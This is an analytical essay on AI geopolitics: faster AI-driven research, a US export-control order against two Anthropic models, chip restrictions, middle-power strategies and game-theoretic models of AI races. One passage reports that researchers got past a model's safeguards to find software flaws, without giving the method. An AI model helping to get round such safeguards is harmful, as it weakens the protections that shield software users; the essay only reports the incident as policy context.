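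In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that a doubling of the pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. If more computing power and better methods normally contribute half of progress each, and growth in computing power stays the same, better methods must arrive three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding those methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it without more computing power takes nine times as much labour.

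Cotra estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, after allowing for uncertainty and for new ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's employees informally guessed twelve times. If she is right, a follower would need AI of similar quality to catch up. Hiring ten times as many researchers would not produce ten times as much useful work, because they would spend much of their time coordinating.

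Cotra thinks the process could reinforce itself extremely quickly, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson, more cautious, says in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that the study convinced him AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating. The speed-up shows that extra labour can help despite a shortage of computing power, but the shortage could still become a serious limit later, and some new methods may work only in larger models. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

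### What faster research would do to the gap

METR studied one company, so its results do not show how fast Chinese research is accelerating. Suppose only the leader speeds up, doubling its pace, while a follower that starts six months behind continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader is ahead by 18 months of progress at the old pace, three times its original lead. In calendar time, the gap has grown by half, to nine months, because the leader reached the follower's current level nine months earlier.

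If the follower also sped up, to one and a half times the old pace, it would still be six months behind after a year. But the leader would be ahead by a year's progress at the old pace, twice its original lead. So the gap between what the two countries' models can do could be growing even if China is reported to stay the same number of months behind.

Whether Chinese companies speed up as much as the leading American ones depends partly on which models they can use. They can improve their research with any model they can buy or build, but the leading American companies can also use their own unreleased models, which outsiders can neither use nor distil. If computing power becomes the main limit on research, access to chips will matter more and the leader's extra AI labour will matter less.

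Davidson's growth argument, in which AI and robots expand the whole economy, also requires more than faster software research. A leader would have to use its software to build factories and machines before others obtained similar AI. China is well placed to compete at this, since it installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Even if it got good enough AI a year after the United States, it might still build robots faster.

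## When can leading countries exclude or coerce those behind?

A country that trails in AI research can still use the leader's AI, as long as someone will sell it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

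Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, offered only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, even Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

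The order came after officials learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. Anthropic, which was defending its own product, said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the researchers' method gave foreigners nothing they could not get elsewhere.

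OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners, and the government approved each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed to this at the government's request but did not want the arrangement to "become the long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners.

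That same day, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to look for security problems itself, work on common standards for later models and report misuse to officials, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government later dropped the limits on GPT-5.6 too.

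The order was awkward for America's allies because it came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced that it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Canada had gained access the same month. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canadian commentators concluded both that middle powers must guarantee their access to foreign models and that relying on American technology is risky. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". He had a point, although Cohere would gain if governments bought fewer American models.

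The episode shows that Washington can take a frontier model away from its closest allies within hours, without a vote in Congress. Washington asked the allies for nothing, so the episode doesn't show that it can use this power to coerce them. Instead, it was Anthropic, an American company already in a dispute with the government over military uses of its AI, that made promises to get the models back.

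The episode is also weak evidence of harm. The controls lasted 18 days, Americans lost access too, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. A future order could be more selective. Dean Ball, a former White House official, warned Anthropic's users that they should expect to prove their citizenship, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). If AI companies build such checks, the government could cut off foreigners but not American voters and firms, which would make the decision much easier.

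### When a refusal becomes a threat

Exclusion means refusing to sell something, and coercion means threatening to refuse unless the buyer does something it would rather not do. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a country gains influence from trade because it can stop trading, and that it gains more influence when its partners would find it harder to manage without that trade.

Whether countries that lead in AI can exclude or coerce those behind depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best systems and cheap or openly available ones. Suppose the best AI raises a country's income from 100 to 110, while a model that anyone can download would raise it to 107. If the supplier cuts the country off, the country's income falls by less than 3%. A government might well accept that loss rather than give up a military base. But if the best AI raises income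 to 140 and the free model still raises it only to 107, the country loses nearly a quarter of its income, which is about as bad as a severe depression.

Cutting off another country also hurts the seller. An American company that stops selling to Germany loses the revenue, and its German customers may switch permanently to a rival. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military AI, which leaders can restrict, from economic uses, where leaders gain by spreading their systems.

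A threat also has to come with a believable promise to keep supplying a government that complies. A government that expects to be cut off whatever it does has no reason to give in. This makes coercion harder than exclusion, and a supplier that changes its rules every few weeks may be quite bad at coercion.

### Refusing to sell chips

A supplier can cut off access to a model overnight, but the chips a country has already bought keep working after sales stop. The effect of refusing to sell chips therefore builds up slowly. Suppose two countries start with equal computing power, and one doubles its stock every year while the other can't add to its own. After three years, the second has an eighth as much as the first.

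Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. China has done better than the country in the example, because it makes some chips itself and has bought others legally or through smugglers. But the restrictions still seem to have hurt it. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed, and went back to chips from the American company Nvidia, according to UTS (2025). It used Huawei's mainly for running finished models. Huawei's chips have probably improved since then.

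American governments have had trouble deciding what the restrictions are for. The Trump administration has sold exemptions, which it would not do if its main aim were to keep China behind. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, which UTS compares to charging a toll on a bridge. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, for 25%.

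China also found a way to retaliate. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and wind turbines. In October 2025 it announced strict controls on exporting them. Within weeks, China agreed to suspend those controls for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend a new rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The United States kept its main controls on chips. Still, China had won a concession despite being behind in AI, by threatening to withhold materials that are much less advanced than chips but just as hard to replace.

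Friendly countries have no guarantee of getting chips either. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three tiers. It would have let eighteen close partners buy freely but limited how much computing power most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland, could import. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

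### Cyberattack

A country with better AI may be able to find flaws in other countries' computer systems before those countries can repair them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about this and argues that they are stronger working together. Middle powers have some reason to be anxious, since even China's Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the top American models on the government hacking test in July, and most countries have no model of their own as good as Kimi.

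Losing access to models makes this worse, because defenders use the same tools as attackers. During the last few days of June, selected American organisations could search their networks with Mythos 5 while foreign partners were still waiting for access.

Cyberattacks can do a lot of damage, but they have been a poor way to make governments change their policies. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours, and Ukraine made no concessions. To make a threat convincing, an attacker has to show what it can do, and the victim can then look for the flaw it used and repair it. Commodore Perry could use a show of force to make Japan sign unequal treaties because the Japanese could do nothing about his warships' guns even after seeing them. AI might make cyber threats more effective if it found new flaws so quickly that repairing one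 made little difference.

Spying is a more likely use of the advantage, and the country spied on may never find out. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments over the years. The agencies had many of the machines rigged so that they could read the messages. The customers bought from abroad because they could not easily make good cipher machines, and for the same reason they could not tell that the ones they bought were weak. A government that buys a foreign AI system to handle its correspondence could likewise be unable to tell whether others are reading it.

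### Learning of a danger late

A country can also be harmed by learning of a danger later than others. Suppose an American AI company, while testing an unreleased model, finds a mathematical weakness in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The company tells the US government first and publishes no details. The US government might warn a few close allies, while other governments would learn of the problem only from the news.

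A government that learns of a weakness in an encryption method first can replace its own encryption and, in the meantime, read other countries' messages, including any it recorded years earlier. The harm from a late warning depends on how long replacement takes. Suppose a country needs three years to change its systems and hears about a weakness three months after its rival learns to exploit it. It is exposed for three years and three months, but only the last three months are due to the late warning. If the rival never tells anyone, the exposure could last for decades.

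Something like this has happened with ordinary software. For about five years, the US National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows so it could use the flaw for spying. It warned Microsoft only after someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, attackers whom the United States and Britain have identified as North Korean used the flaw to spread the WannaCry virus. In Britain, one of America's closest allies, the virus disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. But the hospitals had had two months to install the fix, so slow maintenance was at least as much to blame as the late warning.

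### Four scenarios

How much any of this threatens a middle power depends on how AI develops. A middle power is a country with a capable state and economy that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI on its own. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy 2026), by three colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sets out four scenarios based on how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. Those two variables also suggest who would lose most in each scenario and what would help them.

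| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Who probably loses most | What would probably help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Countries that supply nothing the leader needs | Control of a scarce supply |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Countries whose firms and governments adapt slowly | Rapid adoption, help for displaced workers and strong cyber defence |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Countries outside the leader's circle of allies | A negotiated place in the top tier, or a joint alternative |
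| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Countries that put off adoption or spend heavily on models they could get cheaply | Skills, infrastructure and widespread use |

In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies build AI that others can't easily copy. More computing power keeps bringing large gains, the companies stop rivals from training on their models' answers, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington would then have the power and the motive to keep the best systems to itself. Winter-Levy expects American security agencies to push for limits on distribution and thinks the government agencies of some allies might get special access, while the public would not. Some middle powers' best hope would be to hold a position in the supply chain that made Washington reluctant to cut them off.

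In Transform or Die, nobody can withhold much AI technology, because good copies appear within months. The danger comes from the changes AI causes. Companies that adopt it could quickly put their competitors out of business, and criminals would have nearly the same tools as governments. If a country fell behind, it would probably not be because a foreign supplier had denied it access.

Tiered Access may suit coercion better than Chokepoint World. If progress is slow, the leader has time to write rules about who gets what and on what conditions. The buyer has time to comply, but also to build an alternative. Adopt for Advantage is the most comfortable of the four for middle powers, and the closest to Jeffrey Ding's account of how electricity and machine tools spread.

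The two variables are related, as Winter-Levy acknowledges. If progress comes mainly from huge amounts of computing power, it may be fast and favour the country with the most chips. That makes Chokepoint World and Adopt for Advantage somewhat more likely than the other two.

Progress is clearly fast, but the premium on having the best model varies with the task. For writing emails or summarising documents, a cheap Chinese model is probably almost as good as the best American one. For hacking, the gap in July was very large. A country could therefore be in something like Transform or Die for most of its economy and Chokepoint World for its security services, and no single strategy would be right for both.

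### Building a frontier model together

Middle powers could try to end their dependence by building their own frontier model. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries, though this need not leave them dependent on the United States or China. Several countries acting together might do better. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues for a joint project because middle powers must otherwise either risk exploitation by adopting American or Chinese systems, whose suppliers could, for example, steal their data or restrict the service, or hold back and risk falling further behind economically and militarily.

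Anton Leicht, another researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a joint programme would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's write-up of a June 2026 interview with him. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea together produce more than $30 trillion a year, so the annual cost of $125 billion would be about 0.4% of their income. They could afford it, since many of them spend five times that share on their armed forces.

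A joint project would probably face harder problems than funding. Leicht himself had earlier argued in *A roadmap for AI middle powers* against countries building their own models, because they lacked the energy, computing power and talent. Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The project would have to buy most of its chips from Nvidia, so the United States could obstruct it the way it obstructs China. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* discusses this possible retaliation, along with tariffs and an end to intelligence sharing. The partners would also have to agree on where to put the data centres and who could switch the model off. Leicht doubts that the project will happen.

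Airbus is an encouraging precedent in some ways. European governments founded it in 1970 because no single European company could compete with the American aircraft makers, and in 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. Its first aircraft flew with American engines, so it did not need to be independent in everything. But catching up with Boeing took 33 years, and airliners were improving far more slowly than AI is now.

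A joint model might be worth having even if it never reached the frontier. In the earlier example, the best AI raised a country's income to 140, and losing access to it reduced that income to 107. If the partners had a model that raised income to 130, losing the best one would reduce their income by about 7% instead of nearly a quarter, so they would be much harder to threaten. Comparing the joint model to a failed race to the frontier is then too harsh, because it would protect the partners even in second or third place.

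### Controlling a scarce supply

Winter-Levy thinks leverage over the AI supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the most dangerous ones. Chatham House gives the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch company ASML as examples of specialisation in that supply chain. ASML is the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government could stop those machines from reaching American companies' suppliers, it would seem to have strong leverage.

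So far, the Netherlands has mostly used this power on America's behalf. Under American pressure, it has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 it restricted some older ones. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some legal control over where they are sold. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defence.

An embargo against the United States would also be hard to target and slow to work. Most of the world's advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so Taiwan would suffer first. ASML's machines already in Taiwan would keep running at least until they needed the company's engineers or spare parts, so the embargo would take months or years to have an effect. That may be too slow in Chokepoint World. The United States would also have a strong reason to spend whatever was needed to replace ASML, though that would be slow too.

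Such a position is therefore more useful for deterring a cut-off than for winning a dispute. If both sides know that each can hurt the other, they may avoid restricting trade. The main problem is that few countries have such a position, and a government can't create one quickly. Taiwan needed more than forty years to get from its licence with RCA to the frontier of chipmaking. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests that middle powers combine the assets they have and open their public contracts to each other's companies. This could help their AI firms grow, but a Canadian ministry, for example, would have to accept that its software might come from a South Korean company.

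### Siding with a great power

Aligning with a great power doesn't require a monopoly. According to Chatham House, it gives a country quick access to the most advanced technology without the full cost of developing it. The United Arab Emirates has invested heavily in American AI for this reason. But the junior partner may have to accept the great power's standards, and will have little room to object if that power changes its priorities.

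*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes a bolder version of this strategy for democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. It takes Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world further, imagining a United States so far ahead that it might produce 99% of world output. Before that happens, the paper argues, America needs allies to help it beat China, and these democracies should offer that help in return for guaranteed continued access to frontier AI and military technology.

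Allies would find it difficult to make America keep its side of the bargain. They are most useful to it while the outcome is in doubt, but most of their reward comes afterwards, when it needs them least. The proposal itself raises the question of what Britain could realistically do if the United States then refused it access. A treaty would help a little, but allies would be safer demanding much of their reward in advance, in chips, training and factories on their own soil.

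Forethought suggests that a middle power could get some of this from companies instead of governments. It could host a company's data centres in return for guaranteed access, buy shares in the company, or use so much of its AI that cutting the country off would be expensive. Hosting might also strengthen the company's bargaining position with Washington.

But a company can't promise more than its government allows. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a British user would have lost Fable 5 even if it had been running in a data centre in Wales. British police could seize the data centre, but that would be a hostile act against an ally, and the data centre would be much less useful without the company's engineers and updates. Shares are a better hedge in one respect, because a country that lost access to the AI would still receive part of the profits, unless the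 US government took those too.

### Using other countries' AI quickly

Leicht and Ball recommend that middle powers stop trying to win the race to build frontier AI and concentrate on using it well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* describes middle powers as having working economies and bureaucracies, so unlike the poorest countries they "have something to transform". In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht also argues for importing frontier systems from the United States.

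This strategy has the best historical support, because the countries that gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies were often not the ones that invented them. It is also fairly cheap and can begin immediately. Its main drawback is dependence on foreign technology. A hospital that has reorganised around a foreign model has more to lose from an order like the one in June than a hospital that never used the model.

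That cost is easy to exaggerate when the frontier premium is small. Take the country whose income is 110 with the best AI and 107 with a free model. If it avoids foreign suppliers and always uses the free model, it gives up 3 every year. If it uses the best AI and keeps the free model ready as a substitute, it gives up 3 only in years when the supplier cuts it off. Even if that happened every other year, the country would be better off than if it had avoided foreign suppliers, provided that switching was cheap. Governments can make switching cheaper by requiring public bodies to test a second model regularly and by keeping copies of open models on domestic computers, where nobody can withdraw them.

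If the premium is large, a free substitute offers little protection, and a country that relies only on fast adoption could be open to coercion. It would then also need one of the more expensive strategies. Leicht warns that countries without their own frontier models may get all of AI's risks and few of its benefits. That seems too pessimistic if they can still buy the best models from several competing companies, but it could easily be right if they can't.

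Competition between great powers gives buyers some protection. Chinese AI is already spreading through the developing world, often as part of larger deals for cloud computing or telemedicine, according to UTS. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Jane Munga argues that Washington is neglecting this contest, and that African developers choose between models on practical grounds such as price and access. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that the United States has only a short and probably shrinking period to shape how AI spreads. Each time Washington cuts off a friendly country, it gives other countries a reason to try a Chinese model. This should restrain Washington for as long as Chinese models are good enough to be a real alternative.

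## Does racing protect a country from being left behind?

The United States and China can't settle for buying frontier AI from each other, because each fears being cut off. The usual advice to both is to race, which means building the technology as fast as possible and accepting more danger to develop it first. If one country decides to race, it can push the other into racing too, even if both would rather go slowly.

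Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two equal countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated AGI programme. Suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 4. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first and expects a payoff of 7. A country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of being first, so it expects 8.8. But if either accelerates, both face new dangers, such as AI that nobody can control, and these dangers lower each country's payoff by 3 on average.

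If its rival holds back, a country gets 7 by also holding back and 5.8 by accelerating, so holding back leaves it 1.2 better off. Once the rival accelerates, the danger exists whatever the country does, and the country can only affect who comes first. It then gets 2.2 by holding back and 4 by accelerating, so holding back leaves it 1.8 worse off.

This can happen even if the rival doesn't accelerate. With these numbers, a country does better by accelerating if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will.

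American restrictions on chip sales to China set off a real reaction of this kind. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that the restrictions "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese government and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41%. China had long been trying to build up its chip industry, so the restrictions sped up an existing plan. Chan thinks they have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run.

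### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

If the danger lowers each country's payoff by only 1 instead of 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 7.8, more than the 7 it gets if neither accelerates. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but when both accelerate, each gets 6 instead of 7.

With the danger at 3, the countries are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or coordination game. Each prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and to accelerate if the other accelerates. Both outcomes are stable, but both countries prefer the one where they hold back.

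Abraham and colleagues show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

where A is the value of being first, B is the value of being second, c is the cost of the danger to each country, and x is the chance that a country comes first if it holds back while its rival accelerates. In the example, the left side is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8. If c is above 1.8, the game is a trust dilemma.

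A treaty needs punishments in a prisoner's dilemma because each side gains by cheating. In a trust dilemma, good inspections could be enough, since neither side wants to cheat as long as it is confident that the other won't.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence imply that the race is a trust dilemma. People who want to race usually believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. But if both are true, a country about to lose has a strong reason to attack first, and the winner's government might gain enough power to threaten democracy at home. The race would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI. This is a good reply to someone who wants to race because the stakes are so high, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks war and loss of control are both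 very unlikely.

According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, if disaster is as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of disaster passes 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

These thresholds don't depend on how bad it would be to lose, because the post assumes that if both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence and so nobody loses. A reader pointed out that a leader might value winning very highly, since superintelligence could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. That would raise the thresholds.

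Countries also choose more than once. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a series of rounds in which AGI may arrive, and both countries earn ordinary benefits from AI in the meantime. In the prisoner's dilemma above, accelerating alone gains a country 0.8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the country will still hold back as long as caution brings about 0.09 a year more in ordinary benefits than acceleration does. If the chance is 50%, caution has to bring 0.8 more. So cooperation gets harder as AGI seems closer. Caution might not bring more ordinary benefits at all, since companies with better models tend to sell more.

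### Rivalry, numbers and knowledge

The best-known model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of ability and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as ability minus precautions, wins. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI works safely, so a level of 0.7 means a 70% chance of safety and a 30% chance of disaster.

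A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins.

The table shows the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when the ability gap between the best and worst possible teams matters as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
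|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk in this model, and having fewer teams usually does too. But if each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

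Surprisingly, the race is safest when no one knows anyone's ability. If everyone knows everyone's ability, a leader with a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead, while a leader with a big lead can still be careful. AI companies publish test results for their models, so the real race is probably closer to the last column than the first.

Inspections could still help, because countries need to know whether a rival is keeping to an agreement. Knowing exactly how close the rival is to winning is different, and may only frighten them. An inspection system could in principle check compliance while revealing little about the rival's progress, though that would be hard to arrange if the evidence for both is in the same data centre.

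Armstrong and colleagues assume that a rival's victory can be as bad as a disaster. If leaders think that losing control of AI would be much worse than losing to China or America, the model overstates how much they would skimp on safety.

### A simple example

In the following invented example, a disaster can be worse than defeat. Two equal states can each race or pause to make the technology safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If either state races, there is a 15% chance of a disaster in which each state loses C. A state that races alone always wins. If both pause, one of them still gets the technology eventually, with even odds and no risk of disaster.

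| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 − W/2 | 0.85 × (1 − W) − 0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.85 × (1 − W/2) − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses and the winner takes everything (W = 1), pausing is worth 0.5. Racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so pausing is better once C exceeds 2.33. If W is only 0.4, pausing is worth 0.8 and is better once C exceeds 0.33. People who doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive therefore have a reason to pause even if they think a disaster would be fairly mild.

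If the rival races, racing is always better, by 0.425 × W. High values of C therefore make a pause possible but don't guarantee it. Whether it happens depends on what each state expects the other to do.

That result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If W were 1 and a second racer raised the risk from 15% to 20%, a state that thought C was above 8 would pause even while its rival raced.

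When W is 1, defeat is worth nothing, so a C of 2.33 means a disaster much worse than total defeat. Many people would set C far higher for human extinction. But in the Cold War some Americans said "better dead than Red", and a leader who really believed this would set C at zero and race.

### Four outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use the same payoffs in a fuller model, where one state can be ahead and a lone racer doesn't always win. They also take 15% as the risk from racing, a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

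P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), Δ is the size of the lead, and σ is the uncertainty. When σ is large, a lead and racing both matter less. The disaster risk depends only on the winner's precautions, so a state that pauses and still wins is safe.

Each state has two thresholds. If its rival pauses, it pauses when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − p) − 1

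and if its rival races, it pauses when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − p) − 1

where B is 0.15/σ, the boost from racing, and p is that state's own chance of winning when both choose the same. The thresholds produce four possible outcomes. The table gives the values of C that lead to each one when W is 1 and σ is 0.1, for two equal states and for a pair in which the leader has an 88% chance of winning.

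| Outcome | What the states do | Equal states | Leader well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

People who favour racing fear subversion, in which the laggard races while the leader is careful. This raises the laggard's chance of winning to 38%, from 12% if both pause. The leader accepts this because it would still win 62% of the time, and racing too would add to the risk of disaster.

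A clear lead also helps safety, because a state that is well ahead will pause without any promise from the other, and the laggard will follow if C is above 3.6. Equal states must trust each other to pause unless C is very high.

More uncertainty (a higher σ) makes a pause easier. If σ is 0.2, equal states will pause together when C is above 0.8, and each will pause even if its rival races when C is above 2.2. The parameter σ is better understood as the amount of luck in the race. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations one of the two states always gets superintelligence.

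The model's most important weakness is that its "moratorium" is slow development that ends with perfectly safe superintelligence. If a pause left a 5% risk, the threshold in the simple example with W at 1 would rise from 2.33 to 3.75. The model also leaves out the benefits both states would lose during a pause that lasted decades.

Roussel and colleagues list other limits. Their model has two states, which agree about C, choose once each and stop as soon as one wins. Real governments also have to consider elections and companies. The researchers expect extra competitors to make a pause harder, and suspect that more uncertainty about who is ahead would make it easier. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

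They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023, new government AI safety institutes, and President Biden's order requiring companies to share safety test results. But President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025. Polls find that most Americans are worried about AI, but this is better evidence about voters than about the people who would have to agree to a pause.

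### How a country can race and still lose

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues describe three risks for a country that races. It could lose the race, start a war or lose control of its own AI.

When only one country can win a race, racing gives the others little protection against being left behind, and the country that starts the race may be one of them. Britain faced a similar problem when it built HMS Dreadnought, which made Britain's own large fleet of older battleships obsolete.

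War is possible because a country that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may prefer to strike first. It could attack the rival's data centres, or a crisis over Taiwan, where many of the world's chips are made, could escalate into war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would readily attack another nuclear power. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war but more likely to ignore the danger of losing control of AI.

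Racing makes a loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for safety research. It also encourages secrecy, so outsiders can't check for mistakes, and makes rivals less willing to work together on safety.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued instead that safety is a reason to race, because a country well ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to make its AI safe, which it couldn't do in a close race. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives him some support, since in it the winner takes more precautions the further ahead it is when abilities are public.

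But the lead only helps if the government and its companies choose to use it to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. They also think it could be difficult to reach superintelligence without provoking China, and then to get Beijing to accept American safety rules. If China responds to an American sprint by sprinting too, both countries may take more risks without the lead getting any bigger. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports keeping an existing lead more strongly than it supports starting to sprint.

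A country can also prepare for AGI without betting on being first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. These steps would be useful whichever country reached AGI first, and they are less likely than a sprint to frighten a rival into racing. But they would not help much against an opponent with a decisive advantage.

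### Does regulation cost a country the race?

Few governments are seriously considering a moratorium, so the practical argument is mostly about ordinary regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way for America to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

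In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that this reasoning depends on three false assumptions: that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, that the rules slow companies down substantially, and that the security gained by being first outweighs the new dangers from weaker rules.

On whether leads last, Abiri cites data from a website where users compare models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

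These figures are now out of date. On the harder tests of late 2026, the best Chinese model was 28% behind, and the gap may have been growing. Abiri is probably still right that leads have so far lasted months rather than decades, but that could change if AI speeds up AI research.

If he is right that leads don't last, a country that loses a few months to safety rules can catch up too. Someone who thinks every month matters because the leader will soon be too far ahead to catch has to show that leads will last this time.

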